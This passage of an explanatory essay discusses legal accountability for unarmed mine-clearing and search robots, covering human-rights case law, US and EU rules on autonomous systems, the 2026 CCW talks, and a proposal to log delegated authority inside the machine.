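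A state may also owe a duty to people on land that nobody has cleared. In *Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered mine explosions near a Chechen village in 2000. Russia and the families disagreed about who had laid the mines, but the court said it did not need to decide. It found that Russia had violated the right to life because the authorities knew the area was mined and had neither cleared it nor properly marked it off and warned people. A handover certificate would presumably not protect a state that later learned of mines in the certified field and did nothing.

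### Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover an unarmed search robot?

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mostly doesn't cover machines that clear and search. It requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and it requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. But it doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. The truck-lane robot is unarmed and isn't a weapon, so the army can issue it without that review, even though dozens of drivers' lives may depend on its report. The directive also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, but that exclusion covers the explosives, not the machines that search for them.

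A robot that chose suspected mines and blew them up without an operator would be a harder case, because it would act much like an autonomous weapon, but its purpose would be to make ground safe. This difficulty hardly arises if a person places each charge and gives the order to fire.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that tells security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Blycha and colleagues report that it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and that in November there was no public evidence of a new version. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what "autonomous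 weapons" means. Even a better definition of a weapon would not cover a machine that only searches.

Recent policy on defences against drones uses the same distinction to speed up legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September under which lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Although the memorandum doesn't cover mine detectors, it shows how easily officials can assume that a sensor is harmless because it can't shoot. The duty in Additional Protocol I to review new weapons is broader because it also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which may well include a machine whose reports determine where shells land.

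The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, so Malik and colleagues go too far in describing the act as excluding state actors. The act covers a civil defence agency that searches collapsed houses with a robot, but not a private company working only for the army. If an army lends its robot to a demining charity, the exclusion doesn't cover the charity's use. Where the act does apply, its strictest duties are limited to listed high-risk systems. The list doesn't name mine detection, though it may include software that decides where to send emergency crews first.

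The review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommending whether it should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. The CCW works by consensus, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains, so any member can block a stronger text.

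An instrument on lethal weapons would probably not cover a search robot either. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. That failure may matter more to people who live with mines, because the convention's protocols contain several of the duties to record and clear explosives.

### Recording every delegation under a named officer

Few of these rules apply to the robot itself, so liability depends largely on showing later who authorised it to do what. Australia's defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and requires the armed forces to document each delegation and transfer of accountability. Blycha and colleagues propose building this documentation into the machine.

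Under this proposal, the army first registers the robot. A digital document tied to that entry names the officer in charge and sets the limits of the robot's authority. A transfer to another officer takes effect only when it is entered in the document, and an officer who delegates further can pass on no more authority than they hold. A component inside the robot checks each planned action and permits it, refuses it or refers it to a person. It also logs the version of the orders in force and a digital fingerprint of the data behind each decision.

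The example is a fictional rescue drone that loses its radio link in the mountains. The drone stores four of its rules on a dedicated chip and won't make any manoeuvre that breaks them. When the link returns, the drone sends back its log. A cancellation can't reach the drone while the link is down, so the drone's authority also expires at limits the planners set in advance.

The proposal would settle some disputes that investigators now have to resolve from people's memories. In the lane, it would show whether the officer ordered two passes or three. It would also show whether a contractor departed from instructions, which could decide a case like *Hencely*. A superior would find it harder to claim afterwards that a junior officer had acted alone.

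But the log would show very little about the missed mine. It records decisions about actions, and driving past an object that the sensor didn't register is a permitted action. A robot could therefore miss every mine in the lane and still return with a log of only permitted actions. Investigators could use the fingerprint to prove that nobody altered a recording, but they couldn't rebuild the recording from it. They would need the raw sensor data and the detector's settings, and somebody would have to pay to store them for as long as people use the land.

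Naming an officer in a register doesn't make that officer liable either. The officer is no guiltier under Article 28, and a family that *Feres* bars from suing still can't sue. A court or an inquiry can use the record as evidence, but it may lead them to blame the officer too readily instead of the people who bought the robot. The register can also hide a risk that builds up over many decisions. The 20 lanes, each opened at a risk of just under 3%, would produce 20 separate entries, none of which would show the combined risk.

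Nobody has yet tested the proposal in the field, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. They also leave its use with lethal weapons for a later paper. Unarmed search would be a good place to try it, because there a refused manoeuvre or a lost log entry causes delays more often than deaths.

Any trial should also decide who may read the records. Malik and colleagues note that a state can document everything internally and disclose none of it at home. For autonomous cyber weapons, they propose that the government notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The body could then question the reviewers in closed session, because false answers are harder to keep up in person than on paper. Of the six oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Their scheme covers only offensive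 operations, not mine searches, but the same closed questioning could let an outsider ask why the army bought this robot and which mines it had never tried to find.
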